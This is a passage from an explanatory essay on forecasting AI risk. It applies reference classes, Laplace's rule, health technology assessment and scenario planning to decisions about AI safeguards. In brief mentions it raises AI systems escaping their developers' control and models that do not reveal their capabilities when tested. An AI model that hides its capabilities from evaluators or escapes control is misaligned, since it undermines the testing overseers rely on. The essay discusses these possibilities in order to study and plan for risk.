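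Flyvbjerg lets planners use a smaller adjustment only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjustments made without objective evidence can make estimates too optimistic again. The same condition could apply to an AI company that dismisses the record of earlier models on the grounds that its own safeguards are better.

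The adjustment depends on which projects count as similar. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) used 355 rail projects, only 18 of them British. The median overrun was 19%, about half the earlier figure of 40%, but 80% of projects overran by no more than 60%, close to the earlier 57%. The update would have greatly lowered a budget based on the median overrun but barely changed one meant to be enough for 80% of projects.

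The record for computing projects shows the danger of looking only at the median. Across 5,303 projects, the median cost overrun was zero, but the mean was 42%, even with the most extreme 5% at each end left out. Most of the projects met their budgets, but a minority exceeded them by a lot.

The UK government report concludes that the method outperforms others only when the past projects are similar, large and numerous enough, and suggests that 20 to 30 projects are enough to be useful. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits. Flyvbjerg says that it may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that good reference classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. His best cases are projects that are new to the people building them but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro. A good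 reference class is harder to find for an AI model with a capability that no model has had before.

### When the event has never happened

Flyvbjerg had 46 rail projects with known overruns, but an evaluator may have a class of similar cases in which the event never happened. Dividing zero by the number of cases gives a probability of zero, which is hard to believe after only ten cases.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for this in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is:

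(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula follows if, before the first trial, you consider every underlying rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. It amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without.

When an event has not occurred in n trials, statisticians use the "rule of three" to find how high its rate could plausibly be. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in n trials would be less than 5%.

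Suppose AI has never caused a particular kind of disaster. One analyst counts the ten years since systems became capable enough to worry about, another counts the 70 years since AI research began, and a third counts 200 releases of advanced models.

| Record without the event | Laplace's rule, for the next trial | Rule of three, 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1/12 = 8.3% | 30% (exactly 26%) |
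| 70 years | 1/72 = 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 200 model releases | 1/202 = 0.5% | 1.5% |

The 0.5% looks low because it is the risk of a single release rather than a whole year. Under Laplace's assumptions, if n trials have passed without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). If companies release 50 models a year, the chance for the next year is 50/251, or 20%. This is higher than the estimate from the analyst who counts ten years, because at that pace the 200 releases cover only four years. Most of the difference between the three analysts comes from their choice of starting date, which the formula does not determine.

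### Counting the failures to build AGI

Tom Davidson used a modified form of Laplace's rule to forecast when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. His report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), treated each period of research as a trial that could succeed or fail. He wanted a starting estimate for someone who knows how long people have been trying but ignores how AI works.

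Davidson found that Laplace's rule itself had severe problems here. With no trials at all it gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), so in 1956, when the field began, it would have put the chance of AGI within a year at 50%. His version lets the forecaster choose the probability for that first trial, using common sense and other reference classes. The forecaster also chooses the starting date, what counts as a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly repeated failure lowers the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of p, the probability after n failures is:

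1 / (1/p + n)

Setting the first-trial probability, p, to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. If each year from 1956 counts as a trial, the record to 2020 is 64 failures. With that record, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, while setting p to 1/300 gives 4%.

Davidson also tried counting researcher-years and computing power instead of calendar years. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* contrasts this approach with forecasts based on the inner workings of AI. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless, because AGI research has no clear "first trial" from which to estimate the probability of later ones succeeding. The complaint has some force, since researchers build on each other's failures, so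 the chance of success doesn't stay the same every year. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Anyone updating it would have to consider what AI systems have learned to do since 2020, which is much more informative than a few more years without AGI.

### Trends are reference classes too

Laplace's rule and the rule of three assume that every trial has the same chance of producing the event, which is a poor assumption for models that improve every year. Suppose the annual risk of some AI disaster doubles each year. The past ten years together then carried about as much risk as next year will (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or almost 1). Ten years without a disaster would count as roughly one trial, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of a disaster next year at 1/3 instead of 1/12. Counting trials by computing power, as Davidson did, is one way to give recent years more weight.

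A forecaster who extends a trend is also using a reference class, one made up of past changes rather than past levels. If the best score on some test was 20% two years ago, 35% last year and 50% this year, a no-change forecast for next year is 50% and a trend forecast is 65%. Both are outside views. Kahneman and Tversky combined the two in an example about predicting England's share of a future market for urban transport systems. They suggested starting from England's current share of the market in various technologies and adjusting for the long-term trend in its trade.

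For capabilities, the trend is usually a more sensible starting point than a forecast of no change, which implies that progress will stop. But this trend can't continue for long, since it would pass 100% within four years. It also describes only the score, so a forecaster needs other evidence to say what score would make a model dangerous.

### Which cases count as similar

Every case belongs to many classes, which can lead to very different forecasts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's publishing example, the class could be books by the same author, books on the same topic or all hardcover novels. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only two of them, while most of the thousands of hardcover novels have little in common with the book in question. If a forecaster narrows the class far enough, it contains only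 the case they want to predict.

The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem remains even if we treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Someone who gives a new model a 2% chance of causing harm bases that figure on certain facts about the model, and must still decide which facts to use.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried in 2023 to collect the reference classes for human extinction caused by superhuman AI and combine them. The exercise covered five classes for extinction, each with several ways of measuring the outcome. These are the results for a 50-year period:

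| Reference class | Outcome measured | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | Other species die out | 6.7% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Other proposed threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Humanity dies out | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Humanity dies out | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
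| Current AI systems | One kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% | 58.5% |
| All classes combined | | 3.75% | 0.03% | |

No invention has caused human extinction, so for that class Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary escape. After n inventions without an extinction, it gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1), which is 6.3% for seven inventions and 0.6% for eighty. These figures are very close to the two ends of the range in the results, and the estimate depends on how finely you divide the history of technology. Freitas-Groff also used the logic of the rule of three, with a stricter 1% cutoff, to calculate the highest extinction rates plausibly consistent with the record. These averaged 31%.

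Freitas-Groff weighted the averages, starting from equal weights, reducing them where two measures were nearly the same, and then giving the most weight to the arrival of new species and the next most to other extinction threats. Before taking geometric means, Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next lowest value. The resulting estimates of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. The arithmetic mean of everything is more than a hundred times the geometric mean, a much larger gap than for the five hypothetical experts.

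Choices within a single class matter just as much. After humans arrived, 67% of the genera of very large animals died out. A forecaster who treats AI as equivalent to humans can use that figure. But humans belong to one of four living genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other three, so the average across the four genera is 17%. Averaging the same extinctions over all 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%.

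Those extinctions also took many thousands of years, so a 50-year forecast needs an assumption about how fast AI would act. Freitas-Groff gave equal weight to two possibilities. If AI acts no faster than a biological species, the figures based on humans fall to zero. If its speed depends on how much computation it performs, 50 years is long enough for the full effect.

The historical record is also a flawed guide to the risk of human extinction, because people can only look back from a world in which humanity survived. The record shows no extinctions whether the past risk was high or low. Freitas-Groff points out that this matters less for recent man-made threats, which have not existed long enough for survival to be much evidence of how dangerous they are.

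A separate calculation estimated what share of humanity's resources AI would come to control, based partly on the shares held by governments and corporations, which are in a sense more intelligent than any individual. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff calls the whole exercise rough, and it contains at least one error, since the geometric mean for current AI systems is higher than the highest value in its class. Its most useful result is that only a few of the extinction figures reach 50%, among them the raw figures for large animals and the worst rate of product defects, so someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone needs an argument from outside the record.

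### The objection that no class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such exercises altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that past cases are a guide to a future event only if similar processes produce both. Coin tosses meet this condition best. Accidents meet it less well, and insurers' estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events meet it much less well, and human extinction by AI less still. In their view, we can draw qualitative lessons from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but can learn nothing from them about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

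Narayanan and Kapoor also quote an opposing view from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. Tetlock's example was the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and there are past cases of each. Tetlock defends the same approach for events that seemed to come without warning, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even these events are far less unusual than extinction by AI.

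Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) concede in *False Dichotomy Alert* that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer. The tournaments that established those methods used questions about events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

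But they also argue that people who refuse to estimate probabilities end up relying on them anyway. Governments can't guard against every imaginable disaster, and critics have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. An official who acts on one story and ignores another has judged the first more likely or more serious. Officials therefore need some way of ranking threats, but it doesn't follow that they can get one from the case of the mammoths. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the record offers almost no guidance on the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI.

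Most of what evaluators have to judge is more familiar, such as how many criminals would try a new tool, how long a software company takes to fix a flaw, or how often a safeguard fails in its first year. These all have records, even if the AI capability does not, so a forecaster can use the records for some factors in a risk estimate and leave the others to a panel. When there is no class of similar cases, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which developers underestimated the costs of two inventions can be comparable even if the costs themselves have nothing in common. Similarly, an evaluator who finds no precedent for a capability can check how far off earlier forecasts of AI capabilities were and widen the range of their own estimate to match.

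A range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the risk of extinction is too wide to set policy by, but it can still show that an estimate is extreme. Someone who says 90%, or one in a billion, has to explain why every reference class is misleading in the same direction. For ordinary projects, the UK government report found that forecasts were most accurate when planners combined the outside view with the details of the case. An evaluator can do the same by publishing the estimate from each plausible reference class beside the panel's own and asking the panel to explain any large gap.

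## Starting from the decision, as in early health technology assessment

A risk estimate that ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is still precise enough for some decisions. If a safeguard is worth its cost at a risk of 1 in 10,000, nobody needs a better estimate before paying for it. Since the mid-1990s, health economists have reasoned this way about drugs and devices still in development. They also ask which unknowns are worth investigating before anyone decides.

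In health technology assessment (HTA), specialists from several disciplines use explicit methods to work out the value of a drug, device, test or procedure, usually to help a health service decide whether to pay for it. Early HTA happens sooner, and an international working group published the first consensus definition of it in 2025. *Defining early health technology assessment*, by Grutters, Bouttell and colleagues, defines it as an explicit assessment of what a technology could be worth, even if it is still only a concept, to help people decide whether to develop it further, study it or invest in it.

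The group had found nine definitions in the literature and used a Delphi survey to settle on one. In the first round, 133 people responded to a draft and proposed 26 alternative terms. In the second round, 99 people voted on a revised version, and 86 of them (87%) agreed or strongly agreed, above the 70% threshold for consensus that the group had set in advance. Agreement was still 85% without the 13 voters from the working group, who all voted in favour. The vote established an agreed definition, but it isn't evidence that early assessments are accurate.

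The argument for assessing early is that by the time good evidence arrives, the developer has spent the money and hospitals may have come to rely on the product. Goodman, in an editorial also titled *Defining early health technology assessment*, quotes an assessor's remark from 1987: "It's always too early until, unfortunately, it's suddenly too late!" Early assessors work around the lack of data by asking how good the technology would have to be to change the decision. The answer depends largely on facts about the present, such as what a disease costs now and how much the health service will pay for better health, so an economist can calculate it before anyone has tested the technology. If the technology would have to be impossibly good, the developer can stop, which the industry calls "fail fast, fail cheap" (IJzerman, Koffijberg and colleagues, 2017, *Emerging Use of Early Health Technology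 Assessment in Medical Product Development*).

Assessors have begun to consider AI, but as a product that a hospital might buy. Goodman suggests that early HTA could assess AI foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods can handle the most advanced AI tools in health care. These methods apply to a dangerous capability only by analogy, with a safeguard in place of the new device and the harm it prevents as the benefit. The analogy has some historical basis, since the American technology assessors of the 1960s and 1970s, whose work preceded HTA, concentrated on effects that were "unintended, indirect, or delayed".

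### The most a technology could be worth

Headroom is the most a new technology could be worth if it worked as well as it possibly could. McAteer (2011), in *The use of health economics in the early evaluation of regenerative medicine*, calls it a "back of the envelope" calculation:

headroom = (value of a healthy life year × largest plausible gain in healthy life years) + savings elsewhere

Health economists measure a product's health gain in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health. They convert this gain into the highest price at which a health service should be willing to buy the product. If the product costs more than that to make, it isn't commercially viable, however well it works.

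*Headroom approach to device development* (Girling, Lilford and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a surgical stapler for haemorrhoids that reached the UK in 1998. Analysts later calculated its headroom using only information available up to 1995. They expected 90% of patients to leave hospital two days sooner, which at £300 a day would save an average of £540 per patient. They also expected patients to be in less pain for two weeks, which they valued at 0.24 × 2/52, or about 0.009 QALYs.

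To put a price on those QALYs, the analyst needs the health service's threshold. In England this comes from NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth their cost. In 2026, following a government decision, NICE raised its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, the first such change in its 26 years. The new range applies to technology appraisals, which mostly cover medicines. When it took effect, the government had not decided whether to extend it to the separate programme that assesses most devices, diagnostic tests and software.

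| Threshold per QALY | Value of less pain | Hospital savings | Headroom per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £185 | £540 | £725 |
| £25,000 | £231 | £540 | £771 |
| £30,000 | £277 | £540 | £817 |
| £35,000 | £323 | £540 | £863 |

By 2007 the stapler was selling for £420 and NICE recommended it. Most of the headroom comes from the hospital savings, so the choice of threshold barely affects it. A developer who doubted the result would have done better to check the figure of two days in hospital.

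A large headroom shows only that a product could succeed. Absorbable pins for correcting a deformity of the big toe had a large headroom, but similar pins were already sold cheaply for other conditions, so no one would have paid the higher price. Girling and colleagues recommend optimistic assumptions at the start of development, when continuing is inexpensive and dropping a good idea could mean a large loss. By the time of the launch, they want the developer to assess the product as critically as a demanding buyer would.

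The same calculation can set an upper limit on the value of an AI safeguard. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the most likely damage, based on simulated experts' estimates, rose from $103 million to $196 million a year with a much stronger AI. A perfect safeguard, one that kept every gang from using that AI, would therefore save about $93 million a year in the most likely case. The average saving would be higher because of the small chance of enormous losses. But 95% of the simulated results were below $2.9 billion, so a company considering a $5 billion safeguard would have to justify it by the other harms it prevents. An analyst who wants to rule out a danger this way should assume that the capability is as harmful as it plausibly could be, because that assumption gives the safeguard its largest plausible benefit.

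### Solving for the unknown

A standard health technology assessment takes a product's price and effect and calculates the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). In a threshold analysis, the analyst sets the cost per QALY at the most the health service will pay and solves for whatever is still unknown. *A toolkit of methods of development-focused health technology assessment* (Bouttell, Briggs and Hawkins, 2021) describes such models as a way to tell developers what price or performance they need.

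In *Recommendations for the use of Early Cost-effectiveness Analysis*, Mahon, Paul Choudhury and colleagues demonstrate the method on "dummymab", an invented drug for a type of skin cancer. They assume that it halves the death rate compared with the existing drug, and that the manufacturer hopes to charge £29,963 a year. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, the highest justifiable price is £27,574. The manufacturer could lower the price, or keep it and calculate the smallest effect that would justify it.

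They then recalculated the price under seven other assumptions. It fell to £18,314 if the drug stopped helping once half the patients would have got worse or died, and rose to £42,553 if some patients went into long-term remission. Of the seven, only the assumption of long-term remission supports the price the manufacturer wants, so the manufacturer now knows to investigate whether some patients do go into long-term remission.

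For a safeguard against an unseen AI capability, the natural unknown to solve for is the probability of harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion. The break-even probability, at which acting and not acting have equal expected cost, is:

$50 million / $10 billion = 0.5%

The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of harm is above 0.5%. The five hypothetical experts' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 30%, and they combine to 1%, 1.4% or 6.9%, depending on the rule used. All three figures are above 0.5%, so the organisers don't need to settle which rule is right.

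That conclusion depends on the safeguard working every time. If it prevents the loss only a fifth of the time, its expected benefit is a fifth as large and the break-even probability rises to 2.5%. The arithmetic mean of 6.9% is still high enough to justify buying it, but the other two combined figures aren't. In that case, testing the safeguard could be more useful than surveying more experts about the danger.

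### What to ask experts

Early models still need some numbers that only experts can supply. IJzerman and colleagues list a Markov model of a heart test that patients could use at home. Markov models move simulated patients between states of health with set probabilities, and this one used probabilities obtained from experts. Bouttell (2021), in *Features, process and methods of early health technology assessment to inform developers*, worked on three diagnostic tests in development, including one to predict which patients would respond to a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The first estimates came from published research and expert opinion, supplemented by small clinical studies where they existed. Bouttell found that even a simple clinical model could separate technologies with potential value from those with little.

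Assessors often lack time for a careful expert panel, such as the one in the Medical Research Council's protocol. NICE gives outside assessors about nine weeks for an early assessment. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, who carry out these assessments at the University of Exeter, say in *NICE's early value assessment* (2025) that structured elicitation is unlikely to fit that timetable unless assessors use experts NICE has already recruited and start training them very early. But assessors would then have to commit to a panel before reviewing the evidence and learning whether they needed one.

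A threshold analysis can reduce the experts' work. In SaferAI's study, each expert gave about 50 estimates. A panel advising on the $50 million safeguard would mainly have to judge whether the probability is above 0.5%, and someone who can't choose between 2% and 20% can still answer that. However, telling experts the break-even figure gives them an anchor, and anyone who wants the money spent then knows how high an estimate to give. Organisers can avoid both problems by collecting the estimates before they reveal the threshold.

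### The value of finding out first

Sometimes the best decision is to pay for more information. Girling and colleagues imagine an implant for heart failure that costs £5,000 to make and adds £3,000 to the cost of a patient's care. One group of experts expects patients to gain 0.5 QALYs, and another, equally credible group expects them to gain nothing. At £30,000 per QALY, the headroom is £12,000 if the optimists are right and minus £3,000 if the pessimists are. The average, £4,500, is less than the £5,000 cost of making the implant, so a developer who relies on the average will give up.

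A developer who can run a trial first has a better option. If the optimists are right, each implant brings in £12,000 − £5,000 = £7,000. If the pessimists are right, the developer cancels the product and makes no implants. An even chance of £7,000 or nothing is worth £3,500 per implant, which may be enough to pay for the development and the trial.

That figure depends on the experts holding two extreme views. If their opinions instead form a bell curve centred on 0.25 QALYs, with a standard deviation of 0.125, a trial that settles the question is worth only £1,260 per implant. With sales of 200 implants in the first year, the developer should spend no more than £252,000 on development, including the trial. A smaller trial that halves the uncertainty (measured as variance) is worth about £830 per implant.

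A similar calculation works for an AI safeguard. Suppose the $50 million safeguard lasts a year, and an evaluator thinks the annual risk of the $10 billion loss is probably 0.1% but might be 1.1%.

| True annual risk | Evaluator's probability that this is the true risk | Expected loss without the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | $10 million | Go without |
| 1.1% | 0.2 | $110 million | Buy the safeguard for $50 million |

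The average risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.1% = 0.3%, which is below the break-even probability of 0.5%. An evaluator who has to decide now should go without the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $30 million. If the evaluator could learn the true risk first, the expected cost would be:

0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $18 million

The information is therefore worth up to $12 million. A real study would be less reliable. If it detects the high risk 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, the expected cost is $23.6 million and the study is worth $6.4 million. A study is also worth less if it takes longer. If a perfect answer arrives halfway through the year, and half a year of the safeguard costs half as much, the information is worth $6 million.

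Information is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. If the two possible risks were 0.1% and 0.4%, the evaluator would go without the safeguard either way, and so would have no reason to pay for a study, even though one risk is four times the other. Mahon and colleagues recommend choosing what to study by how strongly the result depends on each input and how much the research would cost and how feasible it would be, as well as by how uncertain the input is.

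### Approval with conditions

A health service can also use a product while it collects the missing evidence. NICE launched its early value assessments for this purpose in 2022, mainly for low-risk products such as digital therapy. NICE (2025) has since replaced them with early-use guidance, which works in much the same way.

NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets a deliberately low standard. A product needs a "plausible potential" to meet a need and offer value for money, and the health service must be able to manage the risks of using it. The committee can recommend using the product while evidence is collected, using it only in research, or not using it at all. If it recommends use, it has to name the uncertainties that matter for the next decision, and further research should normally be able to resolve them within three years. Hospitals may use the product only while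 someone is collecting that evidence. The committee also needs more confidence in the product if using it involves large costs that the health service can't recover.

By May 2025, NICE had published 21 early value assessments and recommended 19 for further evidence collection, according to Lovell and colleagues. The evidence was often limited. In one assessment of digital therapy for depression, the assessors could estimate cost-effectiveness for only three of seven products. Johnson, Orozco-Leal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 reports in *Methods used in early value assessments for NICE* and found that only seven included or planned a formal appraisal of study quality. Five did not state how many people had extracted the data.

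Lovell and colleagues worry that companies will not collect the evidence they promised, as has often happened with similar agreements for drugs. NICE can withdraw its guidance, but the assessors see no clear consequences for poor data beyond a greater chance of a negative decision later. Stopping is also expensive, because a hospital is unlikely to recover what it spent on training staff and connecting the product to its computer systems, and it may have to spend more to remove the product.

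An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to a limited group of users while it measures uplift and looks for misuse. The permission would list the questions to answer and expire on a fixed date. Three years would usually be too long, because developers may have replaced the model several times by then. The approach suits models that run on a company's servers, because the company can cut off access. Nobody can recall copies of a model that anyone can download, so under NICE's rule on irreversible costs, a developer would need much stronger evidence of safety before releasing one.

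### How well headroom predicted adoption

Few studies have tested whether early assessments predict what happens later. Girling and colleagues say such validation is largely absent from the literature on medical devices. Bouttell adds that companies keep much of their work confidential, so the published cases are probably incomplete and unrepresentative.

The main test of the headroom method is *The use of early economic evaluation to inform medical device decisions* (Chapman, 2013). Chapman retrospectively calculated the headroom of 20 devices and compared the results with whether the NHS adopted them. The method approved 92% of the devices that the NHS adopted (its sensitivity), and the NHS did not adopt 67% of the devices that the method rejected (its negative predictive value).

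With only 20 devices, those percentages must come from very small counts. If all 20 entered the calculation, the percentages fit only three rejections, one of them mistaken, and 17 approvals, of which the NHS adopted 11 or 12. The headroom method therefore gave the correct prediction for 13 or 14 devices. Predicting that the NHS would adopt every device would have been correct for 12 or 13, one fewer in either case.

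Chapman warns that the results come from devices that were already close to market. Most of the hopeless ideas had presumably been dropped by then, leaving few for the method to reject. The method might do better on ideas at an earlier stage, but this test can't show that. Combining headroom with facts about patients and the market generally indicated a device's prospects well. Chapman also interviewed 12 potential users, who raised concerns about time, expertise and objectivity. An AI company assessing its own safeguards would find it at least as hard to be objective.

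This is weak support for using headroom to predict what will happen, and it has little bearing on break-even analysis. A break-even probability is calculated from the cost and the loss, so it is as good as those two figures, and there is no forecast to check. People make a forecast when they judge whether the real probability is above or below the break-even value.

### Where AI differs from a medical device

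Most medical devices with important uncertainties can go through a trial before many patients receive them, and until then they can't injure anyone outside the trial. Girling and colleagues stress that waiting is valuable only if the uncertainty will shrink before the developer has to commit, and that it may not shrink if the necessary study would be impossibly large. Waiting to see what happens is a poor substitute for a trial. In the example above, the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the risk is 1.1%. Ten years without a disaster would lower that probability only to 18%, and the public would be exposed to the danger throughout. Value-of-information analysis is still useful for the parts of an AI risk that researchers can test, such as how much a model helps a novice.

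Medical assessors also know roughly how many people a device could affect, because they can count, for example, haemorrhoid operations. Nobody can count the future uses of a general-purpose AI model. This is most a problem for headroom, which requires an estimate of the largest plausible benefit. Headroom works better for a particular harm with a known group of victims, as in the ransomware study.

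Another difference is that HTA has an official price for health, whereas no one has set an equivalent price for the harms of AI. The price in HTA is a policy choice, and NICE accepts up to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of some ultra-rare diseases. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, each of whom would lose 30 QALYs, the loss is £90 billion at £30,000 per QALY and £900 billion at £300,000. A £50 million safeguard then breaks even at a probability of 1 in 1,800 or 1 in 18,000, respectively. An evaluator can publish both figures and let elected officials choose between them.

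A company that wants the NHS to buy its device has a reason to provide evidence, but AI developers can usually sell their models without an evaluator's approval, and other people may bear most of the harm. If a developer would pay for only 5% of a $10 billion loss, the $50 million safeguard breaks even for the developer at a probability of 10%, compared with 0.5% for society as a whole. At a probability of 3%, the safeguard would be worth buying for society but not for the developer. Analysts therefore have to state whose costs a break-even calculation counts, and a provisional approval needs a regulator who can enforce its conditions.

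Human attackers adapt to safeguards much more often than diseases adapt to a health agency's decisions, although bacteria do become resistant to antibiotics. If one company blocks dangerous requests, some attackers will switch to another company's model or look for a way around the block, so a safeguard that works in a test may prevent much less harm in practice. This affects every method here, but the effect is easy to calculate in break-even analysis, where the threshold rose from 0.5% to 2.5% when the safeguard worked only a fifth of the time.

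The test could also fail because the model doesn't show what it can do. If the study in the earlier example detected the high risk only 40% of the time instead of 80%, its value would fall from $6.4 million to $1.6 million. A reassuring result would then hardly change the evaluator's mind. The medical methods don't correct for this, because they assume that a product behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

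### When the loss has no ceiling

A patient can lose at most a lifetime of good health, so the losses considered in HTA are finite and fairly small. The possible losses from AI have no obvious limit, and the break-even probability falls as the loss grows. For a safeguard that costs $50 million, it's 0.5% if the loss is $10 billion and 1 in 200,000 if the loss is $10 trillion. If the loss is the death of eight billion people, with each life valued at $10 million, it's about 1 in 1.6 billion. Nobody can determine from an expert panel or historical record whether a probability is above or below that. Almost any safeguard would pass, including a useless one, because nobody could prove that its chance of preventing extinction was lower.

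Treating the loss as infinite makes the calculation useless. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, so a safeguard that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.01% appears to achieve nothing.

The same problem can arise when every loss on the list is finite. Suppose a $10 billion loss has a probability of 0.1%, and each time the loss doubles, its probability halves. Each size of loss then adds $10 million to the expected loss. An analyst who lists three sizes gets $30 million and rejects the $50 million safeguard, while one who lists six gets $60 million and buys it. The decision depends on how many sizes the analyst lists, and analysts have the least evidence about the largest losses.

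An evaluator can avoid valuing the catastrophe by comparing safeguards. Suppose one costs $50 million and lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, while another costs $20 million and lowers it by 1 in 50,000. The first lowers the probability twice as much per dollar, whatever value anyone puts on the catastrophe. The comparison doesn't show how much to spend in total, and the evaluator still has to estimate how much each safeguard lowers the probability. But if both estimates are too high by the same factor, the first safeguard still lowers it twice as much per dollar.

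## Working through scenarios without relying on one forecast

Comparing two safeguards by how much each lowers the risk still works when the estimates are wrong, as long as both are wrong by the same factor. The errors may differ if the safeguards address different dangers. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could stop a novice helped by a chatbot, but it does nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The better safeguard then depends on how the harm would happen, which experts may not know or agree on. Analysts call it deep uncertainty when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values to use.

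A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability attached. The best argument for using scenarios is that, under deep uncertainty, a plan that works in several futures is more useful than a good guess about one. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Officials needed to ask how their plan would cope with a disease that behaved differently from flu. A more accurate estimate of the probability of a pandemic would not have fixed this problem.

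### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making to describe his step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might happen next. He had no record of such wars to consult, and he thought officials who refused to imagine one would plan badly for it. The accounts drew attention to the points where someone could still choose differently.

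The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Pierre Wack, who led the work, later wrote that the first scenarios were little use to managers because they only combined obvious uncertainties. The next set started from something the planners thought was settled, that some oil-exporting countries were earning more than they could usefully spend and so had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Shell's managers had therefore considered a sharp price rise before October 1973, when war in the Middle East led Arab exporters to cut production and the price roughly quadrupled. People often credit the scenarios with helping Shell adapt faster than its competitors, but the evidence for this comes mostly from those who ran the exercise, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without it.

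### How planners build a set of scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the UK's Government Office for Science built a set of scenarios for officials. In 2023 it worked with more than 70 experts to choose five driving forces that were both very important and very uncertain, such as how fast AI improves and how far countries cooperate. For each force, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every pair of outcomes and dropped the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

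The 2026 update has six driving forces because the team decided to treat how widely people use AI separately from its effect on jobs. AI progress slows in two of the five new scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". Security measures contain most of the harm in the first but struggle to in the second, so comparing them shows officials that slower progress does not necessarily make AI safer. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies in each one.

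Planners also need early signs of which scenario is unfolding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, suggests watching for AI that completes several-week software projects on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. The review advises against tying automatic responses to such signs, because people can't specify the right thresholds in advance and will argue about what crossing them means. AI has already passed professional examinations without much change in policy.

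Someone also has to check the signs often. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), on 20 April 2026 AI could, with 80% reliability, complete software tasks that take a person up to 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that limit to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

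### Robust decision making

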